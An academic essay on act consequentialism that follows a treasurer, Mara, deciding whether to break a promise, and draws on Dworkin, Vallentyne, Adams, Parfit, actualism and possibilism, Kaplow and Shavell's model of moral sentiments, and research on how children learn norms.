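Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets or does, from external preferences, about what other people get or do. Suppose 50 people would use a new theatre and 40 would use a new swimming pool. Another 20, who never swim, want the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre immoral. If the town counts these external preferences, the pool wins by 60 to 50. The swimmers then benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. He thought utilitarianism appeals to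 people because it treats everyone as equals, and that it loses this appeal if a person's chances depend on what others think of them.

In a later essay on whether there is a right to pornography, Dworkin imagined Sarah, whom many people love so much that they want her preferences to count double. If officials count what these admirers want, Sarah gets much the same as she would under a law that gave her double weight. A utilitarian can reply that the sum includes only the admirers' disappointment, which is real even though their theory is false. Dworkin thought this reply too quick, and gave the example of a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences should count equally, he argued, so they must regard the Nazi's theory as wrong and try to defeat it. They cannot then be neutral about whether he gets what he wants.

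Dworkin's argument works better for preferences than for pain. A utilitarian can oppose the Nazi's aims and still think that his headaches are bad for him, and the distress he feels when his aims fail may be too. Dworkin was also asking how a government can justify its decisions to the people who lose out. An act consequentialist who wants the best results for everyone, and does not base the theory on equal treatment, has less reason to accept his restriction.

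The restriction is also hard to apply. Michael Winger, a lawyer who wrote to the magazine about the 1976 essay, objected that arguments for welfare programmes and charity depend on external preferences. Dworkin could answer that hungry people have personal preferences for food, and he had said in the essay that some arguments for equality do not rely on preferences. According to The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference*, critics have also doubted whether there is a clear line between personal and external preferences. Dworkin accepted that they are often impossible to separate, as when a white student prefers white classmates partly because of what he believes about black people.

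In Mara's case the distinction is close to Strawson's division between resentment and indignation. She made the promise to the members, so their wish that she keep it is about how she treats them. Readers of the local paper are indignant on the members' behalf, so their preferences are external. The 1,000 readers from the earlier example add 30 units of annoyance, so her total depends on what she leaves out.

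| What Mara counts | Total if only the club hears | Total if the paper runs the story |
|---|---|---|
| Every reaction | +14 | −16 |
| Every reaction except the readers' | +14 | +14 |
| No reactions | +32 | +32 |

If the paper runs the story, Mara should keep her promise if the readers count and break it if they don't.

### Vallentyne's middle course

Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, looked for a position between counting all feelings and excluding suspect ones altogether. He called welfare from suspect sources, such as malice or meddling, "unauthorized". A person's full welfare includes unauthorized welfare, and their reconstructed welfare is what remains after a theory removes it.

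In his examples, Robert chooses music for himself and Maria. In the first, Robert likes disco and opera equally and Maria likes only disco, but Robert also takes a malicious pleasure in her listening to music she dislikes. In the second, Maria also has a suspect pleasure, because she very much wants Robert to listen to opera. The third adds jazz, which neither enjoys, though each takes a suspect pleasure in the other's having to hear it.

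| Example | Music | Reconstructed welfare (Robert + Maria) | Full welfare (Robert + Maria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disco | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| 1 | Opera | 60 + 0 = 60 | 120 + 0 = 120 |
| 2 | Disco | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| 2 | Opera | 60 + 0 = 60 | 120 + 70 = 190 |
| 3 | Disco and opera as in example 2, plus jazz | 0 + 0 = 0 | 50 + 150 = 200 |

In the first example the full totals are equal, so a utilitarian who counts everything would let Robert play opera, and Maria would lose 60 units to his malice. Vallentyne thought this showed that malicious pleasure should not count at face value. In the second example a utilitarian who ignores suspect pleasure has to insist on disco, although Robert and Maria would both be better off with opera, and Vallentyne thought this was wrong too.

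His solution starts from a condition called No Worsening. It takes the options that would be permissible if only reconstructed welfare counted, and rules out any option that leaves someone with less full welfare than they would have under every one of those options. From the remaining options, he chooses the one with the most full welfare. Disco is best on reconstructed welfare in all three examples. In the first, opera is ruled out because it would leave Maria with 0 instead of 60. In the second, opera makes nobody worse off than disco, so it is allowed, and it is chosen because it has the most full welfare. In the third, jazz has the highest full total but is ruled out because it would leave Robert with 50 instead of 60, so opera is chosen again.

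The same method covers feelings that are excessive without being malicious. In Vallentyne's example, Maria cares about music about ten times as much as he thinks appropriate. Bach would give her 600 units and Robert 50, while Beethoven would give her 550 and Robert 60. Bach has the higher total before any discounting, but Beethoven is best once the theory scales down her enthusiasm, and Robert would be worse off with Bach. So Robert should not have to give way to Maria's fanaticism. The method might similarly protect people from a club member who is ten times touchier than everyone else.

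No Worsening protects the minority in Williams's society, however large the prejudiced majority, because removing the minority would leave them worse off than letting them stay, and only the majority's prejudice counts in favour of removal. Vallentyne saw that this might seem too strict when a great many people would gain a lot and one person would lose a little. He replied that the gains come from malice or something like it, and that in real life the winners can nearly always compensate the loser.

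The condition makes some verdicts depend on options that nobody takes. In an example from the appendix, Robert, Maria and Sue can receive $60 each, or $60, $40 and $30, or $40, $40 and $70. Reconstructed welfare is the money, while full welfare is only the pleasure of being richer than the poorest person. The equal split is best on reconstructed welfare, but it gives nobody any full welfare. Choosing either of the others therefore deprives nobody of full welfare, so both are allowed, and the second wins with a total of 40 units to the third's 30. If the equal split becomes unavailable, the third is best on reconstructed welfare. The second is then ruled out because it would deprive Sue of 30 units of full welfare, and the third wins. Vallentyne accepted this, on the ground that how much we can ask someone to give up may reasonably depend on the alternatives.

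If Mara treats all moral reactions as suspect, the middle course gives the same result as ignoring them. Sending the money is best by 32 on reconstructed welfare, and keeping the promise would leave the clinic's patients worse off. No Worsening therefore rules out keeping it, however much the members would resent the breach. The middle course differs from outright exclusion only when an option that satisfies the suspect feelings leaves nobody worse off. If she does not treat the reactions as suspect, they count in full. So she has to know whether resentment of a broken promise is suspect, and Vallentyne leaves that to each theory.

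### Resentment and prejudice

The club members' resentment and the majority's prejudice both depend on views that a utilitarian rejects, so they are alike by the test in Williams's argument. But they differ in most other ways. The members resent something Mara did after inviting them to rely on her. The majority dislike people for who they are, and those people can do nothing about it except leave.

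A utilitarian also has reason to want people to resent broken promises. Williams thought that a thorough utilitarian would try not to have irrational feelings, which is reasonable advice about racial prejudice. But most consequentialists recommend firm habits of promise-keeping, and people with those habits get angry when others break promises. They cannot adjust that anger so finely that they never feel it when a breach was for the best. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes go off because of burnt toast, and the noise is unpleasant even though the household is better off with the alarm. Resentment of a justified breach is a similar by-product of a useful disposition, and I see no good reason to class it with malice as a suspect feeling.

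Prejudice is harder for an act consequentialist. Its harmfulness is a good reason to discourage it, and often a good reason to ignore it in public policy, but this doesn't show that a prejudiced person's discomfort isn't bad for that person. To leave that discomfort out of the sum entirely, an act consequentialist needs a different account of what is good, on which some suffering doesn't matter because of its source. Such an account is compatible with act consequentialism, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim to count all suffering alike.

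Some norms are prejudiced, and people who have internalised them can be as sincerely indignant at a breach as Mara's members are. Suppose a couple want to marry across a religious divide in a village with a strong norm against it. The marriage would be worth 80 units to them, and 200 neighbours would each suffer half a unit of indignation. If everything counts, the marriage has a net value of −20, and the couple should not marry. Dworkin's distinction would exclude the neighbours' feelings as external. Vallentyne's method would also exclude them, if the theory treats them as suspect, because giving way to them would leave the couple worse off.

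An act consequentialist who counts everything can still favour the marriage if it changes how the neighbours feel. If they have grown used to the idea by the time a second couple wants to marry, and mind only half as much, the second marriage totals 80 − 50, or +30. If the second couple would not have dared to marry without the first couple's example, the two marriages together come to +10.

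## Should an agent treat its own conscience and character as fixed?

Mara cannot change how the club members feel about broken promises before she has to spend the money, so she treats their resentment as a fact, like the price of plants. She also expects to feel guilty, and she may suspect that breaking one promise will make the next easier to break. She can't treat these two forecasts about herself quite as she treats the members' resentment, even though she probably knows her own conscience better than anyone else's, because it is partly up to her whether they come true.

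In *Knowing Yourself*, Baker asks what counts as part of a person's situation. Other people's characters clearly do, as do the objects around her and her own skills. Her own vices affect the results of her choices just as much, but she is responsible for them. If she plans around her bad temper as she would around bad weather, she seems to be disowning it.

### Predicting and deciding

A tennis player might predict that she will lose, because her opponent is better, or decide to lose, to save her strength. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) distinguishes the two by their reasons, which are evidence that she will lose in the first case and the advantages of losing in the second. However much evidence she has that she will make a decision, she still has to make it. But her predictions can be among her reasons for deciding. For example, she may throw the match because she expects to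 lose anyway.

Hieronymi says that people are fatalistic about something when they accept that it does not depend on their decisions and plan around it. This makes sense only when their efforts can't affect it. Someone with a 30% chance of developing a fatal genetic illness, which she can do nothing to change, should plan around the risk even though the outcome is uncertain. Someone who is certain that she will marry her partner should not be fatalistic about the wedding, because it depends on her. So Mara needs to know how likely she is to feel guilty or grow careless, and what she could do about it.

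### Jack and Clare

Good motives can also lead people to do something that is not best. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) imagines Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack plans to stay for the morning but is so excited that he stays all day, studying even the carvings on the choir screen, which he enjoys less and will barely remember. As a result he misses dinner, drives for hours in the dark, which he hates, and has trouble finding a bed. He would have been happier on balance if he had skipped the choir screen and left. But if he had cared enough about the total good to leave on time, he would have enjoyed the whole cathedral less.

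Skidmore (2017) reports in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Might'?* that the philosopher Fred Feldman assigned numerical values to the case in his reply to Adams. The last row adds the best day we can imagine for Jack.

| What Jack wants most | Morning | Afternoon | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see everything | 10 | Stays late, −2 | 8 |
| To do the most good | 5 | Leaves early, +2 | 7 |
| To see everything, until two o'clock | 10 | Leaves early, +2 | 12 |

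At two o'clock, leaving is better than staying by 4 units. But over the whole day, the desire that makes Jack stay is better by 1 unit than the desire that would make him leave. To get the day in the last row, he would have to be absorbed in the cathedral all morning and then, at exactly two, become willing to leave.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes Clare, who loves her child and gives him some benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. In a harsher version, she saves her child's life instead of the lives of several strangers. Parfit assumes that the best motives people can have include strong love for their children, even though this love sometimes leads to worse results. Love that switched off whenever more lives were at stake elsewhere might be better still, but people can't control their feelings that precisely. Parfit calls Clare's act blameless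 wrongdoing. She acts wrongly, because helping the stranger would have had better results, but she should not feel remorse, because it would be wrong for her to lose the love that made her do it.

### Two forms of the objection

Consequentialists who judge motives as well as acts by their results seem to want Clare both to love her child as she does and to help the stranger. In *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, McDougal (2022) sets out two ways to turn this into an objection.

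One objection is that the theory contradicts itself. Clare ought to have the best motives, and she ought to do the best act. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both, and if she ought to do both, she can. But she can't do both. Some philosophers deny that she ought to do both just because she ought to do each, and others deny that "ought" implies "can". Either way, they have to accept that it is sometimes impossible to do everything the theory requires.

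Adams preferred to say that the theory lacks moral seriousness. Under it, Jack can know that he is acting wrongly, not care, and be right not to care. Adams doubted that a judgment people may take so lightly is about moral obligation at all. He suggested limiting duty to what the most useful kind of conscience would demand. With such a conscience, Jack would not feel guilty about an hour at the choir screen, but he would feel guilty about shoplifting and small lies, even when they did little harm.

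Skidmore replies that someone can care deeply about truth without minding every trivial mistake. If Jack thinks the cathedral burned in 1195 rather than 1194 and never checks, nobody would accuse him of indifference to the truth. He can be just as serious about morality and still not mind a slightly wasted afternoon. This reply suits Jack better than Clare, who lets several strangers die, which is hardly trivial. But Adams allowed that conflicts between grave duties and good motives might be tragic without making either less serious.

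### If motives do not settle what people do

McDougal defends consequentialism against both forms of the objection, and the defence depends on how motives work. If motives influence people's acts without determining them, Jack can want only to see everything and still leave at two. He can leave because he sees that it is right, just as a visitor eager to take photographs can obey a ban on cameras out of respect for the rule. If he stays, the failure is his, and nobody has asked him to do the impossible.

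Skidmore objects that Clare's love still inclines her towards the wrong act. McDougal answers that a person can act for a reason that isn't among her desires, so she can be morally serious even when all her desires favour acting otherwise. This is plausible for one afternoon but less so for a lifetime because, as Parfit points out, nobody could always act like a person who cares only about doing good without becoming one.

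### If motives do settle what people do

Suppose Jack could leave early only if he wanted something different. Feldman replies to Adams that leaving early was not an option at two o'clock, and act consequentialists compare only available acts. In the best life open to Jack that morning, he wants to see everything and therefore stays late, so staying late is right. If he could change his desire at two, he ought to do that and leave. Either way, his best motives and his best act are compatible.

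Feldman's critics think his view makes far too many acts unavailable. Skidmore will normally choose coffee because of a mild preference for it, but could still order tea. McDougal gives the example of Cruella, whose cruelty leads her to torture a lost puppy. If her motives determine what she does, then on Feldman's view she has no alternative, and what she does is not wrong.

McDougal agrees with Feldman that Jack should stay, but for a different reason. Jack can leave, but he would have to change what he wants, and that change would do more harm than leaving early would do good. In a parallel example, Deirdre is carrying her daughter when her son asks to be picked up. Picking him up would make him happier, but she would have to put the girl down first, and the girl's tantrum would be worse than the boy's fussing. The tantrum would result from what Deirdre must do before lifting the boy,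 rather than from lifting him, and McDougal thinks a consequentialist should count it too.

On Feldman's figures, though, the wrong desire does harm only in the morning, so if Jack can change his desire at two o'clock, nothing counts against leaving. For there to be a reason to stay, the new desire has to do some harm in the afternoon. In McDougal's case it does, because Jack has a companion who does not mind leaving but would be upset by any hint of calculation. If her distress is 5 units, leaving is worth 2 − 5 = −3, and staying is better at −2. If it is only 3 units, leaving is worth −1 and he should go.

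This account does not excuse Cruella, because she is able to leave the puppy alone and the kinder motive she would need does no harm. But it might change what Mara should do. If she could bring herself to send the money only by caring less about the members, and this coldness would spoil friendships worth 16 units, the total for sending it would fall from +14 to −2. She should then plant the garden, even though the payment itself would not spoil the friendships.

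### Railton's consequentialist

In a 1984 paper, the American philosopher Peter Railton responded to the complaint that utilitarians become estranged from the people they love when they treat every kindness as a contribution to the general good. He applied the distinction between a standard of rightness and a method of deciding to a person's whole life. His ideal agent meets the standard without always thinking about it. She keeps affections and habits that involve no calculation because they do more good than calculating would, and she would try to change them if she found otherwise. A treasurer like this would keep her word because she had given it, and would rarely consider the alternatives.

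Sneddon (2003), in *Feeling Utilitarian*, objects that this answer is incomplete because it pays too little attention to moral psychology. Allowing an agent any motives she likes does not explain how she could hold them together with the standard. Sneddon finds the beginnings of an explanation in Mill, who thought that education could shape a person's conscience. On Sneddon's reading, a well-trained conscience not only makes people feel guilty but also affects what they notice, so that some harmful ideas never occur to them. If that is right, a treasurer who reconsiders every promise to check that keeping it still does the most good may not have the disposition she thinks she is preserving.

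### Professor Procrastinate

Clare's love is worth keeping, but people also have to plan around their faults. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) made the standard example famous in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and she is the best person to do it. But if she accepts, she will keep putting the work off and the review will never appear. If she declines, someone else will write a worse one. Suppose her review would be worth 10 units, the other reviewer's 6, and no review 0.

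Suppose a professor is asked to write a review, but would not write it if she accepted. Actualists judge an option by what would actually happen if the person took it, so they say she should decline. Possibilists judge an option by whether it belongs to the best course of action the person could follow. That course is to accept and then write the review, so they say she should accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree that she is able to write it. They disagree about whether the fact that she won't should affect what she ought to do now.

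The main objection to possibilism is that a person who follows it can bring about the worst outcome. A friend who knew the professor well would advise her to decline. Feldman, a possibilist, replied that the best advice may be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though that is what he should do.

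The objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily, because the professor has no duty to accept if she is too lazy to write the review. Jackson and Pargetter answered that she also ought to accept and write the review, since that is the best thing she could do. She can't both decline and accept, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that she can still do everything she ought. If she accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write it, so she would no longer have that reason to decline.

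A consequentialist who goes by expected value can use the professor's record to estimate the chance that she will write the review. If that chance is *p*, accepting is worth 10*p*, so she should accept only if *p* is above 60%. This is close to actualism. But once she has accepted, she still has to decide whether to write, and her history of not writing is no reason not to.

### Foreseen guilt and a weakened habit

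Actualists and possibilists can both count Mara's guilt as a loss of 3 units, because she can't simply decide not to feel it, although Williams thought that a consistent utilitarian would dismiss it as irrational. She might be able to get rid of it eventually, but Parfit thinks that our deepest motives take a long time to change. The conscience that will make her feel guilty over the clinic also keeps her honest when she is tempted to cheat, so losing it would probably do far more than 3 units of harm. Parfit's account of remorse does imply that, if sending the money was best, she has no reason to add to her guilt by deliberately reproaching herself.

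Damage to her own habits is harder to count. In her original sum, she assumed there would be none. Suppose instead that, after sending the money, she would misspend club funds twice for her own convenience, at a loss of 10 units each time. She could prevent this by asking another volunteer to countersign her payments, which would cause 2 units of trouble and embarrassment.

| What Mara does now | Total for an actualist | Total for a possibilist |
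|---|---|---|
| Plants the garden | 0 | 0 |
| Sends the money | 14 − 20 = −6 | 14 |
| Sends the money and arranges a countersignature | 14 − 2 = 12 | 12 |

A possibilist ignores the two later lapses because Mara could avoid them. An actualist counts them, and would tell her to plant the garden if the third option were unavailable. With that option, both can agree that she should send the money, and they disagree only about whether she ought to need a countersignature. The possibilist still has to count any effect on her habits that she can't control. If resisting temptation becomes harder for her, the added struggle is a harm even if she never gives in.

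Adams considered a similar worry, that "moral holidays" might weaken a useful conscience. He thought a conscience could tolerate small lapses like Jack's and remain stable, as long as the person wanted to live well overall. He left open whether the most useful conscience would object to some thefts and lies that do the most good. If it would also object to Mara's breach, she can't expect sending the money to feel easy, even when it is right.

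### When character becomes an excuse

Baker discusses Bob, who has just lost a tennis match and is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. He should keep away, but his opponent can reasonably resent the rudeness, because Bob is free to shake hands peacefully. In a graver case, Sarah could save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and if she tried, she would give up and run, leaving them all to die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half of them will survive. Sounding the alarm is better than starting and giving up, but she can't justify the other half's deaths by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let everyone die.

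Baker thinks ordinary morality is inconsistent about such cases. We believe that a wrong we foresee ourselves committing can be a decisive reason to avoid a situation, and that an act is right if there is decisive moral reason for it. But we also believe that people can't justify a lesser wrong by pointing to a greater one they would freely commit. Timmerman describes a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this sense, it may be true that she ought to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later, though the first act is still wrong. Bob can then follow the advice to keep away and still owe his opponent an apology.

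Clare has a better defence than Bob, because her love does a great deal of good and his temper does none. But even a disposition worth keeping is not a complete defence. Parfit imagines a criminal who will kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man rightly agrees. The criminal later threatens to ruin his career by releasing the film, and the man helps with minor crimes to prevent this. If he resigned to escape the threat, the criminal would kill the children, so he ought to remain open to this pressure. He still acts wrongly each time he gives in, because he would lose only his career by refusing.

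Appealing to your own character is most suspect when you could easily do something about it. Suppose another treasurer, Colin, says he should send his club's money to a clinic rather than spend it on a garden, because he would never get round to planting it. Counting everyone's reactions, a well-kept garden would be worth 100 units, the clinic 60 and a neglected garden 10. If Colin is going to neglect the garden, sending the money to the clinic is better. But another member has offered to do the planting, and Colin could accept with one phone call. And if he repeats his excuse on a free Saturday when the plants are ready to go in, he is deciding not to plant them.

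## What does it cost to teach or replace a norm, and when does that bear on an act?

Training counts against an act only if the act makes more training necessary. Mara counted 8 units against sending the money to the clinic because she would have to reteach her daughter and the volunteers to keep their word about other people's money. A parent who says "we didn't spend ten years bringing you up to be honest for this" seems to mistake the ten years themselves for a reason.

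### Past lessons, repairs and exceptions

Suppose Mara has put 60 units of effort into teaching her daughter to keep promises. She can't recover that effort whether she plants the garden or sends the money, so it doesn't affect which act is better. Likewise, the fees a family has paid for ten years of piano lessons give the child no reason to practise today, although the skill she gained may. The norm Mara taught her daughter is worth protecting for the good it will do from now on, and it would be worth just as much if her daughter had learned it in a week.

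Breaking a norm can also make repairs necessary. Mara's daughter hears about the money and asks why she should return a borrowed bicycle when another child needs it more. Mara then has several awkward conversations that she would otherwise have avoided, and these count in full. Since only the extra work counts, she should leave out anything she would have done anyway. If her 8 units include 2 for reminding the volunteers of the rules on money, which she does every spring, the right figure is 6, and sending the money is better by 16 units rather than 14.

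Mara may not want to restore the old norm, because she doesn't believe such promises must be kept whatever the stakes. She might prefer to teach her daughter and the volunteers to keep their word unless breaking it would do far more good. That is a harder lesson, and if her act makes it necessary, the effort of teaching it counts against the act.

She should count the cost of either repairing the old norm or teaching the exception, whichever she would do. If she does neither, she avoids the 8 units but leaves her daughter and the volunteers with worse habits, and that loss belongs on the last line of her sum, as the habit effect. Counting both the repair and the harm it prevents would be a mistake, because that harm doesn't happen if she makes the repair.

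Often a lesson becomes necessary only after several breaches. Suppose the volunteers ignore an occasional breach, but the committee has to hold a training evening, at a cost of 8 units, after every fourth one. In each group of four, the first three breaches then add no training cost, and the fourth adds 8. A treasurer who has no idea which of the four hers is should count a quarter of 8, which is 2. If she knows it is the fourth, she should count all 8.

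### Kaplow and Shavell's model

Kaplow and Shavell's *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior* (2007) explains why parents teach so few exceptions to moral rules, even if exceptions would let people do more good. In its model, a planner decides which moral feelings to instil in a society. In each situation a person can do something that brings them a benefit *u* and does harm *h* to others. They feel whatever guilt *g* the planner has instilled if they do it, and a feeling of virtue *v* if they refrain, so they act only when *u* is greater than *g* + *v*. Without these feelings they would act whenever *u* was above zero, whereas the best results require them to act only when *u* is greater than *h*.

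The planner could produce the best results by attaching exactly the right guilt to every act, but human nature gets in the way:

- Guilt has to be the same across a whole class of acts, such as lies or broken promises, because nobody can teach a child a separate amount for each lie she might ever tell.
- Instilling guilt takes time and effort, and more guilt takes more of both.
- People can feel only so much guilt, because feelings become duller with repetition.

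The planner adds up the benefits people get and the virtue they feel, and subtracts the harm, the guilt and the cost of teaching.

Leaving virtue aside, suppose a class contains ten acts. Nine of them each bring the person who does them a benefit of 5 and do harm of 20. The tenth brings a benefit of 30 and does harm of 2. Teaching everyone to feel 6 units of guilt for doing any act in the class costs 10.

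| What people learn | Nine harmful acts | One useful act | Teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 × (5 − 20) = −135 | 30 − 2 = +28 | 0 | −107 |
| Guilt of 6 about every act in the class | 0, because nobody does them | 30 − 2 − 6 = +22 | −10 | +12 |

The guilt stops all nine harmful acts, and only the person who did some good feels any. By the planner's standard that person did nothing regrettable, and the 6 units are lost because the lesson had to be simple enough to teach.

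Suppose that someone in this society comes across another act in the same class, with a benefit of 7 and harm of 2. The act would be worth 5 without guilt, but guilt reduces its value to 7 − 2 − 6 = −1, so refraining is best by act-consequentialist standards. The person in the model would do it anyway, because the benefit of 7 exceeds the guilt of 6 and they ignore the harm to others. If the benefit were 9, acting would be better than refraining, since 9 − 2 − 6 = 1.

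The 10 units spent on teaching don't affect this verdict because they are in the past, but the guilt does, because it is still to come and refraining would avoid it. Past training can therefore still change which act is best, through the feelings it has left behind.

It can even be best to instil more guilt than the harm seems to warrant, because people never feel the guilt that successfully deters them. Suppose an act has a benefit of 11 and a harm of 10. If guilt is also 10, people still do it, and the total is 11 − 10 − 10 = −9 each time. If guilt is 12, nobody does it and the total is 0. Society loses the net benefit of 1 that the act would have without guilt, but avoids the 10 in guilt.

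### The price of an exception

In the ten-act example, the planner could teach people to feel no guilt about the useful act. This exception would save 6 units of guilt, so it is worth teaching if doing so costs less than 6. But if the exception leads even one person to do one of the nine harmful acts with a clear conscience, society loses another 15 units, more than twice the possible saving.

Kaplow and Shavell think people would often misuse exceptions. If guilt depended on a complicated judgement about the circumstances, people would persuade themselves that their own case was special. A detailed rule also requires information that people may not have when they need it. Children learn most of their norms when they are too young for fine distinctions, and one broad lesson takes less time to teach than many narrow ones. Their fuller working paper, *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments* (2001),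 gives self-defence as an exception that may be worth the extra effort to teach, because the rule against violence covers some acts that it would be bad to discourage. Since people can use a lesson for the rest of their lives, a rule or exception is more likely to be worth teaching if the situation comes up often.

Mara's exception does badly by these standards because few treasurers will ever be able to do 40 units more good by breaking a promise, while many will be short of money and able to think of a good cause.

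People have a limited capacity for moral feeling, so a club that makes its volunteers feel terrible about late minutes may find that they feel less terrible than they should about missing money. Parents, schools, churches and governments all draw on the same capacity, and since each bears only part of the harm from using it up, together they may overuse it. The limit also affects whether to teach a norm through guilt or through feelings of virtue. Guilt suits a rule that nearly everyone keeps, such as not pushing into a queue, because few people then have to feel it, while feelings of virtue suit conduct that few people manage, such as a dangerous rescue.

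The model assumes that people treat guilt as a pain to be avoided and weigh it when they decide what to do, but many people who keep promises don't think about guilt at all. Kaplow and Shavell reply that this makes no difference, provided that people behave as if the prospect of guilt moved them. That is enough for predicting behaviour, but it matters to Mara whether anybody will actually suffer the 6 units. A person who keeps promises out of habit might break one for a good reason and feel no guilt.

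### How children pick up norms

Parents do less deliberate teaching than the word "training" suggests. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, review experiments indicating that children understand a good deal about norms by age two or three. In a typical experiment, an adult shows a child a new game with an invented name, and a puppet then plays it differently. Children object, saying things like "This is wrong!", although the mistake does them no harm. By three, they object only if the puppet has said it is playing that game. These objections are better evidence that children have learned a norm than correct play is, since correct play might just be imitation.

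Children sometimes infer norms where there are none. In one study, three-year-olds watched a stranger take rubbish out of a bag and push a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. They copied this pointless act and protested when somebody else handled the objects differently. They did not do so if the adult had signalled that the action was an accident. So Mara's daughter may have learned a norm about money by watching her mother, long before anyone talked to her about promises, and she could learn a different one by watching Mara send the money to the clinic. The study doesn't show how far adults learn from example.

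Some explanations would work better on a young child than others. Three-year-olds accepted a new rule for a game only if every player had agreed to it, and a 90% majority was not enough. Telling a small child that most members would have approved may therefore not persuade them. Children are more forgiving of someone who does harm because they had no choice, but Mara had a choice. As children get older, they come to accept that greater need can justify a larger share, so the need of the clinic's patients becomes a better argument.

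Psychologists disagree about what children bring to this learning. Some think people evolved mental mechanisms specifically for norms. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that children start with general abilities to learn from rewards and patterns, which humans share with other animals, and develop the capacity to reason about norms by interacting with other people. On this view, adults teach children the rules and also help create their ability to grasp them. Schmidt and Rakoczy place most theories somewhere between these positions and think many are still too vague to test against one another.

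Adults contribute in either case. They teach some norms on purpose and, as Heyes puts it, "leak" their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks about what other people have done. Much of this takes no extra effort, because Mara would have grumbled about an unreliable plumber anyway. Maintaining a norm may therefore take less effort than she thinks, but everyday reactions and remarks can teach the wrong lesson just as easily. Children also tend to think that what is common is right. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, and disapproved of a member who listened to another.

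Heyes also reports work by Nichols and colleagues showing that people tend to read a rule as being about their own actions rather than about results. If Mara's daughter is told that she must keep promises, she will probably conclude that she must not break hers, not that she should minimise the number of promises people break. So a norm based on results needs additional teaching.

### The daughter and the volunteers

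Some philosophers justify holding people to norms because it makes them better at noticing and responding to moral reasons. Brandenburg (2021), in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, accepts that this is a good aim but argues that it is not the only one with adults. Children usually need guidance and an explanation of why the norm matters, and adults don't hold grudges against them for long. We often don't know how another adult will take criticism. They may disagree about the norm, and nobody may have the time or energy to settle the argument. Criticism can still do good by revealing the disagreement, because people can then change how they deal with one another.

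If Brandenburg is right, the 8 units cover two different tasks. Mara can explain to her daughter why she broke this promise and why the bicycle still has to go back. She can't re-teach the volunteers this way, because some will think she was right and see nothing to repair, and others will think she is the one who needs the lesson. The result may be a new rule, such as requiring two people to sign every payment. If the committee introduces it because of the breach, the inconvenience counts against sending the money, unless the second signature also prevents losses that outweigh it.

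### Taking over from the teacher

The daughter does not have to depend on her mother for reminders forever. According to Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, to internalise a rule is to take over the teacher's work. Drawing on developmental psychology, Paulson describes this as a gradual process:

1. Children of two or three repeat an adult's instructions aloud but often do something else.
2. At four or five they begin to follow the instructions, which they can do because they now switch between the teacher's part and their own.
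3. Later they give themselves the instructions silently.
4. Eventually they need no instruction, because they simply see the situation as one that calls for a certain act.

A practised musician who can sight-read a score has reached the last stage, while a weaker one has to recall which note each line stands for.

This helps to explain why internalised norms come with guilt. Paulson imagines a charity treasurer who is tempted to embezzle and hears a stern lecture in his head. The treasurer also imagines the lecturer's indignation, and he feels compunction when he turns it on himself. People who can play the teacher's part can easily go on to correct others. Kaplow and Shavell similarly suggest that teaching someone to feel guilty about an act may, with little extra effort, make them disapprove of it in others. If so, Mara's guilt and the members' resentment probably come from the same kind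 of lesson.

Paulson thinks that most adults never complete the process for moral rules, and still have to talk themselves into keeping some of them. Past training therefore needs continued effort to maintain. Most of that effort goes on whatever Mara does, so it doesn't count. But suppose one volunteer has stayed honest partly by imagining what Mara would say. After Mara's breach, the volunteer may find the imagined lecture less convincing. Any added struggle with temptation is a repair cost, just as it would be for Mara herself.

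Part of Paulson's account relies on a disputed theory of how the brain stores concepts, which Paulson acknowledges may be wrong. The point about upkeep depends only on the more modest claim that adults often remind themselves of rules they have learned.

### What act and rule utilitarians would teach

Children need simple moral lessons, but these are sometimes wrong. McDonough notes that lists of rules such as "Don't tell lies" leave out much of the complexity of moral life, because people must sometimes lie or override property rights. An act utilitarian might seem bound to teach children to do whatever has the best results and let them work out the rest.

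Teaching children to calculate the best act would work poorly, because calculating is a bad everyday method even for adults and small children can't do it at all. Kaplow and Shavell add that if people felt strong guilt about every act that fell short of the best, they would soon use up their capacity for guilt, leaving little to deter theft and violence. A broad rule about considering others is still useful where no specific rule applies, but it should carry only modest guilt.

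Sanford Levy wrote about moral education from an act-utilitarian point of view in *Moral education* (1990), and later contributed a chapter called "The educational equivalence of act and rule utilitarianism" to Hooker, Mason and Miller's *Morality, rules, and consequences*. The case for equivalence starts from the fact that teaching is itself an act. An act utilitarian should therefore choose the lessons with the best results, counting the effort of teaching them and the mistakes that pupils will make. A rule utilitarian choosing rules for everyone may also count the effort of teaching them, as Hooker does. Since both would be teaching the same children, with the same limited attention and tendency to make excuses, they should choose much the same rules, and both would teach Mara's daughter to keep her promises. Paulson likewise observes that act consequentialists use the same rules as rule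 consequentialists, but to decide what to do rather than to test what is right.

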